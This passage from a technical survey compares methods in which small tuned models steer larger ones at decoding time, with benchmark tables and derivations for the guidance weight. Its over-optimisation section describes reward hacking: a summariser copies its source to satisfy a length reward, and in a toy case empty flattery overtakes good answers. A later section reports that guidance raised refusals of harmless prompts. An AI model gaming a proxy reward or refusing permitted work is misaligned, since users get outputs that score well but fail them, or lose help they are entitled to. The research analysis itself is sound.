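The large model runs as usual at all other steps. The researchers tried choosing when to steer at random, by position in the answer, by patterns in the model's attention, and by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. Entropy worked best at nearly every steering rate. Steering only the early tokens worked fairly well for refusing harmful requests but poorly for general helpfulness. This fits the location of the uncertain tokens, which were mostly near the start of answers to harmful requests but spread throughout answers to everyday ones.

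Results usually peaked when the program steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. On 100 everyday prompts, GPT-4o rated Qwen3 4B's responses 7.18 out of 10 when the program steered every token and 7.69 when it steered only some. For Qwen3 1.7B the difference was only 0.08, and on harmful requests steering every token sometimes did slightly better. The clearer benefit of steering only some tokens is that the value model needs less computation.

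Those experiments used value models as large as the models they steered. Hu and colleagues also used a 4B value model to steer Qwen3 8B and 14B, and a 3B one to steer Llama 3.1 8B. With these smaller guides, the best results often came from steering an even smaller share of tokens. A small guide's scores may contain more errors, which would make each extra intervention more likely to do harm. But the steered models were also larger than in the other tests and may have needed less help, so the guide's size may not explain the difference. The tests covered harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, judged mainly by a reward model, and did not measure whether steering preserved mathematical or coding ability.

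Hu and colleagues concede that uncertain tokens are not always important ones, and that some confident tokens have large effects later in the answer.

### Weak-to-strong decoding

Song and colleagues restrict the guide to the beginning of the answer. In a preliminary test, they found that untuned large models rarely produce a well-aligned opening by themselves but find such an answer much easier to continue once it has begun. Their method, weak-to-strong decoding, has a 3B guide draft up to 512 tokens. The large model reads the draft and takes over at the first point where

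(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆)^(1/6) ≥ 0.8

Here p₁ to p₆ are the probabilities that the large model gives to six consecutive tokens of the draft. Averaging over six tokens prevents one easy token from triggering the switch.

The guide, Pilot-3B, is Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which the researchers tuned further on preferences for 31,398 prompts, none chosen to teach mathematics or coding. The AlpacaEval scores in the table are length-controlled win rates.

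| Large model | AlpacaEval 2, alone → guided | GSM8K, alone → guided | HumanEval, alone → guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.5 → 20.1 | 82.2 → 82.2 | 54.3 → 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.5 → 23.7 | 82.3 → 82.5 | 51.8 → 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.3 → 23.3 | 82.6 → 85.5 | 62.8 → 65.9 |

Preference scores rose sharply, and performance on mathematics and coding did not get worse. The GSM8K result is stronger evidence against degradation than most in this field, because the unguided models had four worked examples and were already performing well. Pilot-3B lost some ability on both GSM8K and HumanEval during preference tuning, but the large models it guided showed no such loss.

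On GSM8K, however, the large model usually took over very early, so the guide had little chance to do harm. On AlpacaEval the large model took over later, and in 57 of 100 sampled answers the guide had already started on the detailed answer. A stricter switching rule, which made the guide write more, raised AlpacaEval scores further. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the guide's own writing. Song and colleagues did not compare these results with directly tuned versions of the large models, so we don't know how much of the gap to those versions was closed.

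In another experiment, the guide was stronger than the model it guided. Pilot-3B solves 77.3% of GSM8K problems, while the untuned Gemma 2 2B solves 33.6% alone and 39.1% when Pilot-3B writes the openings. Having the guided model take over early protects a strong model from a weak guide's mistakes, but also prevents a weak model from benefiting much from a strong guide.

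## ThinkLogit: passing long reasoning from 1.5B and 7B guides to a 32B model

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn during training to try several approaches, test intermediate results and go back when something looks wrong. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) introduces ThinkLogit, which uses the steering formula to pass this habit to a large model that lacks it.

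The large model was Qwen2.5 32B. The tuned guide, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had learned long reasoning by imitating 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. The untuned guide was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model the tuned guide started from. The researchers set α to 1 and cut off every answer at 8,192 tokens.

### A habit that has to last for thousands of tokens

Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uses of the formula made fairly shallow changes, such as a shift in style or vocabulary. Long reasoning is further from what the large model would write, and the offset has to sustain it throughout the answer. Suppose an answer contains 40 points at which the large model would normally stop and state its result. If the offset keeps the model going 95% of the time at each point, only 13% of answers get past all 40, compared with 67% if it does so 99% of the time.

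The text also grows less like what the large model would write alone. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues found that guidance from the very first token caused a lot of repetition, so they left the first 100 tokens unguided. Without this warm-up, the guided model's accuracy on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, fell from 62.2% to 50.9%, below the large model's unguided 57.2%. Waiting much longer than 200 tokens also lowered accuracy, because the model went back to its usual short solutions. The 2026 version of the paper no longer describes the warm-up but reports the same scores on AMC23 and AIME, so those runs presumably used it.

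Longer answers alone did not make the large model more accurate. With guidance, it went from 1,103 to 5,977 tokens per answer on AIME 2025, and its accuracy rose from 8.3% to 19.2%. When the researchers instead made it continue by inserting "Wait" whenever it tried to stop, it used 8,003 tokens and scored 7.1%. Putting one long worked solution in the prompt also produced longer answers and lower accuracy. In many of the Llama 2 tests, worked examples did about as well as guidance, but here a single example did not.

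### Results on six benchmarks

In the table, MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems from MATH-500, GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has 200 programming problems. Each score is an average over eight attempts per problem. The last two columns show results for 32B models tuned directly on examples from DeepSeek-R1, s1.1 on 1,000 and R1-Distill on 800,000.

| % correct | 1.5B guide alone | 32B alone | 32B guided | s1.1-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
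|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| AMC23 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| MATH Level 5 | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 58.0 | 75.4 |
| Average | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 60.2 |

The guided model beat both the guide and the large model on all six tests. In the proxy-tuning experiments, the chat guide alone would have closed most of the gap at 70B. With ThinkLogit, the guide was slightly worse on average than the large model, so the 7.5-point gain can't come from moving the large model towards the guide's level.

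GPQA is the clearest case of a guide's behaviour transferring without its gaps in knowledge. The guide scored 8 points below the large model, but its guidance raised the large model's score by 4.9 points. By contrast, a 1.1B guide tuned on MMLU questions had made Llama 2 13B worse at a similar kind of test. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had learned a way of working through problems that the large model could apply to facts the guide lacked.

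On AIME 2025, by contrast, the guide was already more than twice as accurate as the large model. Guidance raised the large model's score by 10.9 points, but the gain was capped at about the guide's own accuracy, with the guided model getting only one more answer right out of 240. The directly tuned R1-Distill model scored almost 16 points higher than the guided model.

Overall, guidance closed 45% of the gap to s1.1 and 30% of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The 30% is the better measure of transfer, because R1-Distill had the same kind and amount of reasoning training as the guide. The 45% still matters in practice, because s1.1's training on 1,000 examples is an alternative that takes little compute for anyone who can tune a 32B model.

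Zhang and colleagues also tried training the large model directly, using LoRA on 10,000 of the guide's correct solutions. It scored 61.6% on AMC23, about the same as with guidance, but stayed at 8.3% on AIME 2025. They conclude that copying the guide's solutions is a poor alternative to guidance. But the tuned model's answers averaged only 1,535 tokens on AIME 2025, so the training had barely changed how it answered. Since s1.1 learned long reasoning from a tenth as many examples, the result probably reflects this training run or its data more than the limits of direct tuning.

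Guidance lowered generation speed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second. Guided answers on AIME 2025 also had more than five times as many tokens, so each would take about seven times as long to generate as one from the large model alone. Most of the extra time comes from the long reasoning, which a directly tuned model would also have to generate.

### Larger guides

Replacing the 1.5B guide with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B helped much more than any other change that Zhang and colleagues tried.

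| % correct | AIME 2024 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| 32B alone | 14.6 | 57.2 |
| 32B, 1.5B guide | 22.5 | 62.2 |
| 32B, 7B guide | 35.8 | 69.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.8 | 76.9 |

The share of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B that was closed rose from 25% to 68% on AIME 2024 and from 25% to 64% on AMC23. But Zhang and colleagues don't give the 7B guide's own score, and there seems to be no published figure under the same 8,192-token limit. Scores under a longer limit wouldn't be comparable, because cutting off long solutions lowers the score. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B and 32B members of the R1-Distill family scored 16.2% and 45.8%, so the 7B member alone could plausibly score above or below the guided model's 35.8%. If it scores above, running the guide by itself would give better results with less compute.

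Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, filled this gap for a different kind of guide, one trained by reinforcement learning with the SimpleRL recipe. They applied the formula at α = 1 within the Qwen2.5 family and compared the results with versions of the larger models that had the same kind of training. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests, from GSM8K to AIME 2024.

| Guide → large model | Guide alone | Large model alone | Guided | Directly tuned | Share of the gap closed |
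|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B → 7B | not reported | 39.6 | 44.5 | 50.9 | 43% |
| 1.5B → 14B | not reported | 43.3 | 47.1 | 53.5 | 37% |
| 1.5B → 32B | not reported | 45.3 | 49.3 | 58.8 | 30% |
| 7B → 14B | 50.9 | 43.3 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 85% |
| 7B → 32B | 50.9 | 45.3 | 53.7 | 58.8 | 62% |
| 14B → 32B | 53.5 | 45.3 | 56.2 | 58.8 | 81% |

With the same guide, the share of the gap closed fell each time the large model grew. The 1.5B guide was at a disadvantage because it ran with a different prompt from the one used in its training, but that applies to all three of its rows. For this guide with the 32B model, the paper reports a share of 84% on one test, Minerva, but the share calculated from the scores is 33%.

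Where the guide's own score is known, the guided model beat it on every test, but only by 1 to 3 points on average. A 32B model steered by the 7B guide did about as well as a directly tuned 14B model. The best results needed a 14B guide, which is nearly half the size of the large model, and reinforcement learning at that size takes a lot of compute. Combining guides didn't help. With all three offsets, the 32B model scored 75.6% on MATH500, compared with 80.7% with the 14B guide's offset alone.

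The gains were smaller on the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, the 32B model scored 18.3% with the 14B guide and 27.6% after direct tuning. Its unguided score of 3.3% is one correct answer out of 30 problems in a single run, so the share of the gap that the guide closed is very uncertain.

To explain when transfer works, Ouyang and colleagues measured how closely the offsets from different model sizes point in the same direction. Guidance closed more of the gap when the guides' offset was more similar to the offset from tuning the large model directly. This agrees with the condition for an exact swap, though the comparison covers only a few pairs of sizes.

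The guided model can evidently reach many of the same answers as the directly tuned 32B model without choosing all the same tokens. When given the tuned model's solutions, the untuned 32B model predicted the same next token at 95.2% of positions. Guidance raised this to 96.4%, removing only about a quarter of the disagreements.

### Visual reasoning at 32B and 72B

*ProxyThinker*, published at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, reports similar results for models that answer questions about images. As the proxy-tuning section noted, guidance from a 7B model almost matched direct tuning of a 32B model on visual mathematics. At 72B, the same guide fell much further short of direct tuning. The table uses α = 0.5, and the guide and the directly tuned models all belong to the VL-Rethinker family.

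| % correct | 7B guide alone | 32B alone | 32B guided | 32B directly tuned | 72B alone | 72B guided | 72B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 74.9 | 74.7 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 74.8 | 78.1 | 80.3 |
| MathVerse | 54.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
| MathVision | 32.3 | 38.4 | 39.2 | 40.5 | 38.1 | 39.5 | 43.9 |
| MMMU | 56.7 | 67.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
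| R1-Onevision-Bench | 47.2 | 49.4 | 52.5 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 54.4 | 57.9 |
| Average | 53.1 | 56.8 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 59.8 | 62.5 |

On average, guidance achieved 93% of the gain from direct tuning at 32B and 45% at 72B. The guide added slightly more points to the 72B model (2.2) than to the 32B one (1.6), but the share fell because direct tuning added 4.9 points at 72B and only 1.8 at 32B. Guidance nearly matched direct tuning at 32B in large part because direct tuning had improved that model very little.

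Scores hardly changed on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions that cover many subjects and depend heavily on knowledge. Training had raised the guide's own MMMU score by only about a point, so there was little improvement to transfer.

Two other 7B guides sometimes made the 72B model worse. OpenVLThinker lowered the 72B model's MathVision score from 38.1% to 36.2%, although it had raised the 32B model's from 38.4% to 40.8%. Training had raised OpenVLThinker's own score by 0.2 points, to 25.3%. *ProxyThinker* interprets the 32B gain as a sign that the guide passes on reasoning patterns rather than knowledge, but the 72B loss shows that such a guide isn't dependable.

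A smaller experiment used CV-Bench, which tests counts, positions and distances in images, to compare a 2B guide trained by imitation with one trained by reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained guide scored higher alone, 61.0% to 58.4%. But when each guided a 7B model that scored 62.7% by itself, the imitation-trained guide left the score almost unchanged at 62.5%, while the other raised it to 66.3%. Both guides lowered the 7B model's accuracy on spatial relations, its strongest area, from 80.0% to 73.4% with imitation and 77.2% with reinforcement learning. A guide's own accuracy is clearly a poor way to choose between guides. Imitation is not always the weaker way to train a guide, though, since the main ThinkLogit guide learned by imitation.

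### Training the guide on the large model's errors

Zhang and colleagues trained the 1.5B guide further so that it would correct the large model where it was wrong and leave it alone where it was right. Both models solved harder problems from the MATH training set, five times each. The researchers then paired solutions to the same problem, using two kinds of pair:

- the guide's correct long solution, preferred over the large model's wrong short one
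- the large model's correct short solution, preferred over the guide's wrong long one

They trained the guide with DPO on 10,000 pairs drawn from about 55,000, nearly four-fifths of which favoured the guide's solution. Like *CPT*, this version trains the guide to work with the large model, but it needs only finished solutions and no logits from the large model during training.

| % correct, 32B model | Ordinary guide | Guide trained on errors |
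|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 19.2 | 21.7 |
| AMC23 | 62.2 | 63.7 |
| MATH Level 5 | 55.3 | 58.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.8 | 42.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 54.1 | 52.4 |

The average over the four mathematics tests rose by 1.7 points, while the score on code fell by 1.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained only mathematics. That is plausible, because the data included none of the large model's programming mistakes. But they didn't train a guide on programming pairs to test this, and on 200 problems a change of this size could be partly chance. An earlier version of the paper reported that the trained guide closed 77% of the gap to s1.1 on five tests, but it averaged s1.1's scores incorrectly, and the correct share is about 51%.

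The guide's training data mattered a great deal. The next table gives the guided model's AMC23 score after different kinds of further training for the guide.

| Further training for the guide | AMC23, guided |
|---|---|
| None | 62.2 |
| Both kinds of pair | 63.7 |
| Only pairs favouring the guide's solution | 57.2 |
| Only pairs favouring the large model's solution | 51.9 |
| The guide's correct solutions over its own wrong ones | 58.8 |
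| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 60.9 |
| Imitation of the guide's own correct solutions | 55.6 |
| Imitation of the large model's correct solutions | 44.7 |

Zhang and colleagues present these results as proof that both kinds of pair are necessary. The results also show that further training can easily make a guide worse. Only the guide trained on the full mixture beat the one they started with, by five answers out of 320. With three of the other versions, the large model scored below its unguided 57.2%.

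### Other guides and other families

The formula also transferred reasoning from guides trained by reinforcement learning. One guide was trained on only two problems and scored slightly lower than Qwen2.5 32B on both AIME sets. It still raised the larger model's score from 14.6% to 17.5% on AIME 2024 and from 8.3% to 11.2% on AIME 2025, but did not improve it on AMC23.

Another guide, DeepScaleR-1.5B, steered R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which already reasons at length, with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the untuned guide. DeepScaleR-1.5B scored only 30.0% and 23.8% on the two AIME sets, but its guidance raised the large model's scores from 45.8% to 47.5% and from 35.0% to 37.9%. These gains amount to four and seven more correct answers out of 240. Zhang and colleagues had no 32B model trained in the same way as the guide for comparison.

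To steer models from other families, Zhang and colleagues matched each token in one vocabulary to the most similarly spelled token in the other. On MATH-500, the 1.5B Qwen guide improved 32B models from the OLMo and EXAONE families and a 70B Llama model, with a gain of 25.9 points for EXAONE. The Llama model's gain on AMC23 was more modest, from 53.8% to 55.8%, or to 59.3% with the guide trained on errors. Its answers grew from 2,400 tokens to 3,200, compared with 5,100 for the guide's own answers. The training errors came from Qwen2.5 32B, so at least some of what the guide learned from them applied to a different large model.

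Ouyang and colleagues used an 8B Llama 3.1 guide to steer the untuned 70B model. GSM8K rose from 56.1% to 82.2%, MATH500 from 26.2% to 33.1%, and the harder tests by 1 to 4 points. The older Llama 2 70B did about as well on GSM8K as the unguided Llama 3.1 70B when given worked examples in the prompt, so the newer model can probably do better than 56.1%, and part of its gain may come from format. On code, a 7B guide raised a 14B Qwen model's average across three tests from 62.1% to 66.5%. The paper doesn't give code scores for the guide alone or for a directly tuned 14B model, so we can't check for the cap that appeared with Code Llama.

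### Half-strength reasoning

The first version of the ThinkLogit paper gives results at three guidance weights.

| α | AIME 2025 | AMC23 | Tokens per AMC23 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (large model alone) | 8.3% | 57.2% | 835 |
| 0.5 | 5.8% | 36.6% | 2,399 |
| 1 | 19.2% | 62.2% | 4,343 |
| 1.5 | 13.3% | 41.9% | 3,381 |

With weak guidance (α = 0.5), the model scored 20 points lower on AMC23 than with no guidance, probably because it picked up only part of the long-reasoning behavior. For example, it may have started to doubt a correct solution without enough guidance to finish checking it. In a later appendix that tests five weights on AMC23, α = 1 again performed best.

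The guides trained by reinforcement learning were much less sensitive to the weight. Ouyang and colleagues found good results on MATH500 at any weight from 0.3 to 1.5, and the best at 0.5. In the visual experiments, every weight from 0.1 to 1 helped. This may be because reinforcement learning changes fewer tokens than imitation does, which makes the two models' writing styles less likely to conflict.

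### Does guidance narrow what the large model can solve?

A model can become more accurate on its first attempt while losing the ability to solve rare, difficult problems even when given many attempts. To check for this, all three groups counted the problems each model solved at least once in several attempts.

With the ordinary 1.5B guide, Qwen2.5 32B solved 50% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 40% without guidance. On AIME 2025, it solved more problems in four guided attempts than in 16 unguided ones. Ouyang and colleagues also counted problems solved at least once in several attempts. Their guided 32B model equalled or beat the directly tuned one on all six tests, and sometimes beat the large model alone. In the visual experiments, the guided 32B model was ahead on the first attempt at a sample of MathVision problems, but the large model alone overtook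 it as the number of attempts grew. In that case, guidance made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve but less likely to solve the others.

### When checking doesn't help

Some of ThinkLogit's failures come from the long reasoning it transfers. In one problem, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a pile, and whoever takes the last token wins. The guided model correctly worked out that a player facing 21 tokens can win, but a few lines later it listed 21 as a losing position. The losing positions follow a pattern that repeats every five numbers. The mistake hid that pattern, so the model stopped looking for a rule and simulated the game one number at a time until it ran out of space.

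On one geometry problem, the large model set up the right equations but missed the insight needed to solve them. It rephrased the same condition for more than 1,000 tokens and then guessed. The guide had made the large model keep looking for another approach, but neither model could find one that worked. Zhang and colleagues suggest lowering α when the text begins to repeat, so that the large model can abandon an unproductive line of reasoning, but they haven't tested this.

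## How the guidance weight trades behaviour against capability

Most of the experiments so far set α to 1 or report only the best of a few values. Varying α while keeping the models fixed shows how much of the wanted behaviour each increase adds and how much capability the large model loses. Part of this trade-off follows from the formula alone.

### The price of guidance at one token

Write p for the large model's probability of a token and d for the token's offset. The guided probability is

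q = p × exp(α × d) / Z

where Z is the sum of p × exp(α × d) over the vocabulary. Let m be the expected offset, the average of d weighted by q. It measures how far the guided model has moved towards tokens that the guide's tuning favoured. Differentiating log Z with respect to α gives m, and differentiating again gives the variance of d under q:

growth of m per unit of α = Var(d)

The variance is large when the guided model splits its probability between tokens with very different offsets. It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, in which case a small change in α has almost no effect.

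The KL divergence from the large model is the average of log(q/p), which equals α × m − log Z. Its growth is

growth of divergence per unit of α = m + α × Var(d) − m = α × Var(d)

The ratio of the two rates is α, so each further unit of expected offset adds α units of divergence. The first small increase in α therefore adds almost no divergence, while at α = 2 each further unit of offset adds twice as much as at α = 1. No other choice of probabilities reaches the same expected offset with less divergence, because q solves the same kind of penalised maximisation as in emulated fine-tuning, with d as the reward and 1/α as the weight on the divergence penalty.

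The effect of a given α depends on the size of the guides' offsets. If longer tuning doubled every offset, α = 0.5 would have the same effect as α = 1 did before. A weight that works for one pair of guides is therefore a poor indication of the right weight for another.

The table applies this to the opening section's example, where tuning the guide to refuse less also made it more confident in a wrong answer.

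| α | Right answer | Wrong answer | Refusal | Expected offset | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | −0.28 | 0 |
| 1 | 55% | 41% | 4% | −0.04 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 33% | 66% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16% | 84% | 0.3% | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Raising the guidance weight from 0 to 1 increases the expected offset by 0.25 and the divergence by 0.13. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds another 0.25 to the offset but 0.38 to the divergence.

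### Why divergence is not lost capability

Divergence counts every change in the probabilities, whether it helps or harms. Suppose the large model gives a right answer and a wrong answer a probability of 50% each. At α = 1, the right answer's probability rises to 73% if its offset is higher by 1, and falls to 27% if the wrong answer's offset is higher by 1. The divergence is 0.11 in both cases.

The effect on a score depends on how the score and the offset vary together. Let s be any score for a token, such as 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else. Then

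growth of the expected score per unit of α = Cov(s, d)

where the covariance, like the variance, uses the guided probabilities. Accuracy rises if right answers tend to have higher offsets than the alternatives and falls if they tend to have lower ones.

In the table's example, accuracy falls more for each refusal removed as α increases. At α = 0, removing one percentage point of refusals lowers accuracy by about one point. At α = 1 it lowers accuracy by about five points, and at α = 2 by about thirteen, because hardly any refusals remain by then while the right answer still has a good deal of probability to lose.

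*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) tests how the direction of optimisation affects the result in a related setting, where a proxy score stands in for the true one. Shuffling the proxy's scores among the items kept their spread but broke their link with the true scores, and the average gain fell to nearly zero. Reversing the proxy's sign made the gain negative. Predicting the result therefore requires knowing both the amount of optimisation and how well the proxy agrees with the true score.

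### What sweeps of the steering formula found

Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 in their proxy-tuning study and measured how truthful and informative the answers to TruthfulQA were. Truthfulness kept rising with α. Informativeness peaked at 0.4 and then fell, perhaps because the model declined to answer more often. Declining counts as truthful on this test, so more frequent declining may also explain some of the gain in truthfulness at high weights.

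At the usual weight, α = 1, guidance had little effect on informativeness. Compared with no guidance, the share of informative answers rose from 90.7% to 91.4% for the 13B model and fell from 93.6% to 92.8% for the 70B model. The researchers conclude that users can adjust α to suit their application. But both measures describe how the model answers misleading questions, and the sweep did not include arithmetic or any other test of ability.

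In the weak-to-strong search paper, the best weight for positive film reviews was 4 (β = 1/4), the highest tried, so a higher weight might have scored better. The score came from a sentiment classifier, which doesn't penalise monotonous text. In one sample, guidance at this weight raised GPT-2 XL's score from 0.49 to 5.29, but the continuation used the word "funny" in three consecutive sentences.

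For general instructions, Zhou and colleagues tried weights of about 0.67, 1, 2 and 4. The best was 4 with the Zephyr guide and 1 with the Tulu guide, so the best weight depends on the guides. With the Tulu guide, Llama 2 70B chat's score from one reward model rose from 1.90 to 2.37, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.4 points, so the apparent benefit depended on the judge. The paper reports only the best setting for each pair, so it doesn't show how quickly results worsened at higher or lower weights.

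*ProxyThinker* gives a fuller curve for 7B guides steering a 32B model. As α approached 1.5, the guided model's scores moved towards the small guide's own. On MathVision the scores fell, because both guides were less accurate than the large model. *ProxyThinker* plots the guide's own score as the result at infinite α, but scores could fall below that level if α kept rising, because an extreme weight doesn't always select the guide's most probable token.

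### Errors over a long text

A guidance weight α that is safe for choosing one letter can be too high for writing a page. Suppose raising α adds a 0.1% chance, at each token, of a mistake that ruins the answer. A one-token answer would avoid such a mistake 99.9% of the time, a 300-token answer 74% of the time and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. This calculation is pessimistic because real models can correct some of their mistakes.

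Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, compared weights for the two kinds of task. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it predicts each token. The researchers used the prediction after the first pass as a weak reference:

guided logit = final logit + ω × (final logit − first-pass logit)

The weak reference is an earlier state of the same network, not a separate small model, and it isn't tuned for a particular behaviour. The results are therefore evidence about how the guidance weight interacts with output length, but not about what a small model can transfer to a larger one.

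The multiple-choice tests scored each option by its likelihood, so the model didn't have to write anything. Accuracy on these tests improved over a wide range of guidance weights and peaked near 0.5. When the model had to write its answer, guidance worked well only at weights between 0.2 and 0.3. At a weight of 0.8, Ouro-1.4B, one of the models tested, lost 8 points on GSM8K and 10 on HumanEval. At 1.0, it lost 20 points on GSM8K and 22 on HumanEval.

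Liu, Zheng and colleagues attribute the narrower range to early token changes that compound as the text grows. Compounding can't be the only problem with high weights, because high weights also did some harm in multiple-choice tests. On ARC-Challenge, a weight of 0.5 changed 6.6% of Ouro-1.4B's answers and improved accuracy by 6.4 points on the 20% of questions where the model was least confident. A weight of 1 changed 9.0% of answers but improved accuracy on that same 20% by only 3.9 points. Reducing the weight wherever the model gave one token a clearly higher probability than the others made high weights safer.

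ThinkLogit did harm at half strength and helped at α = 1, so long answers don't always call for weak guidance. The two methods' weights aren't on the same scale, but the best weight for short answers can evidently be too high or too low for long ones.

### Over-optimisation

These failures are examples of over-optimisation, also called reward hacking. A reward is usually an imperfect proxy for what people want. Optimising for it helps at first, but eventually the model produces outputs that score well without being what people want.

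A small example shows how the covariance can change sign. Suppose the large model gives a poor answer with probability 60%, a good answer with probability 39%, and empty flattery with probability 1%, and that their offsets are 0, 2 and 4 respectively. At α = 1, the good answer's probability rises to 72%. At α = 2, it drops to 41%, and flattery reaches 58%. The expected offset rises throughout, so a researcher who tracked only that number would miss the drop in good answers.

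*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (DeRa) demonstrates this trade-off with a deliberately bad reward. Liu, Guo and colleagues rewarded a summarising model only for keeping its summaries within a set range of lengths, so the model could earn the full reward by copying the source and cutting it off at the right length. They then applied the difference between the tuned and untuned versions at different weights. As the weight increased, the length reward rose steadily, while summary quality, as judged by the language model PaLM 2, fell.

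A sensible reward can fail in a similar way. In another test, the tuned model had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without inventing anything. In the example given, the output contained invented claims at a very low weight but not at a weight of 2. At a weight of 5, the model copied the arguments word for word and inserted fragments of nonsense.

The best guidance weight can be above or below 1. On Reddit summaries, weights above 1 beat the original tuned model, and retraining with a correspondingly weaker penalty confirmed the improvement. For models tuned with DPO, weights below 1 did better. These sweeps involve only one size of model. When a small pair guides a large model, the size mismatch is an additional source of error.

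The proxy's quality also limits how much optimisation is worthwhile. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy trained only on an expert model's numerical scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of reinforcement learning. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments withstood optimisation considerably better.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives a limit that depends on both data and effort:

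performance gain grows as √min(log M, K)

In this theoretical model, further optimisation brings no more improvement once the optimisation effort K exceeds log M, where M is the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. Ten times as much data raises log M by only 2.3. The predicted relationship with data fitted best of four candidate formulas in tests with proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. Exponential tilting, one of the optimisation methods tested, reweights outputs by an exponential of their reward, just as the steering formula reweights them by an exponential of its offset.

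The single-token calculation also gives a square root. If Var(d) stayed constant at V, the expected offset would rise by α × V and the divergence by α² × V/2, so the gain would equal √(2 × V × divergence). Doubling the gain would therefore require four times the divergence, even with a perfect proxy.

### Behaviour and capability measured together

No published sweep of the guidance weight seems to include both a preference score and a capability score at every weight for a pair of small models steering a larger one through the ordinary formula. The closest evidence comes from related methods.

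Liu, Guo and colleagues ran DeRa on Zephyr 7B at weights from 0 to 2 and scored it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to 160 questions from 1 to 10. The score was highest at a weight of about 1 and nearly as high at 0.5. They then retrained the model with twice the original penalty, which corresponds to a weight of 0.5, and tested its abilities.

| Zephyr 7B | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
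|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | – | 43.6 | 61.4 | 36.5 |
| Retrained at half strength | 7.23 | 54.7 | 61.8 | 30.0 |
| Original tuned model | 7.37 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 12.7 |

Half strength kept 80% of the gain on TruthfulQA and lost only about a quarter as much on GSM8K as full strength did. The two tuned models scored almost the same on MT-Bench, although one solved more than twice as many arithmetic problems as the other. MMLU scores hardly changed, so a capability check based on MMLU alone would have missed the loss in arithmetic. These scores come from retrained models, and combining models at decoding time with DeRa might not match them exactly.

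The result also casts doubt on some earlier uses of guidance. Zhou and colleagues used the same original Zephyr model as a guide, applying the steering formula with a weight of 4. Tuning had lowered that model's GSM8K score by nearly 24 points, and the offset, multiplied by four, may have carried some of that damage into the larger model. Their instruction-following tests were not designed to detect it.

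*ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses a 3B model to make Llama 3.1 8B refuse harmful requests. For each of the first six tokens, it takes a weighted average of the two models' probabilities, and then a judge model picks the safest of three continuations. Here α is the small model's share of the average, so it can't exceed 1, and the trade-off derived above doesn't apply.

Refusals levelled off at a guidance weight of about α = 0.5, where the guided model refused 94.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, compared with 17.5% without guidance. It also refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that can look dangerous, refusals rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. On OR-Bench-Hard, another such test, they rose from 11.0% without guidance to near 20% at every weight tried, so a lower α would not have solved the problem there. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the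 small model's own tendency to refuse.

Task accuracy fell by only 0.4 points in each of two tests on specialised models, from 77.0% to 76.6% on GSM8K and from 13.1% to 12.7% on medical questions. The medical score was already too low to reveal much damage. Both tests used the default weight, so they don't show whether a stronger setting would have reduced accuracy more.

*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) shows most clearly why safety and capability both need to be measured. Its method steers a model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model computes its logits. At a maximum strength of 1.6, the share of insecure code fell to 10% and the capability score fell by 0.03. A version with a fixed threshold also reduced insecure code to 10%, but the model solved only 5% of HumanEval problems.

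### Choosing α on held-out tests

Two studies of activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states, suggest ways to choose the weight. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) recommends finding the highest strength at which the text doesn't break down, then picking the strength below it that gives the most of the wanted behaviour within a fixed budget for lost quality. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) chose its strengths on one half of the questions and locked them before the final tests, because choosing on the test questions would inflate the results. Combined with the lessons of the sweeps above, this gives a procedure for the steering formula:

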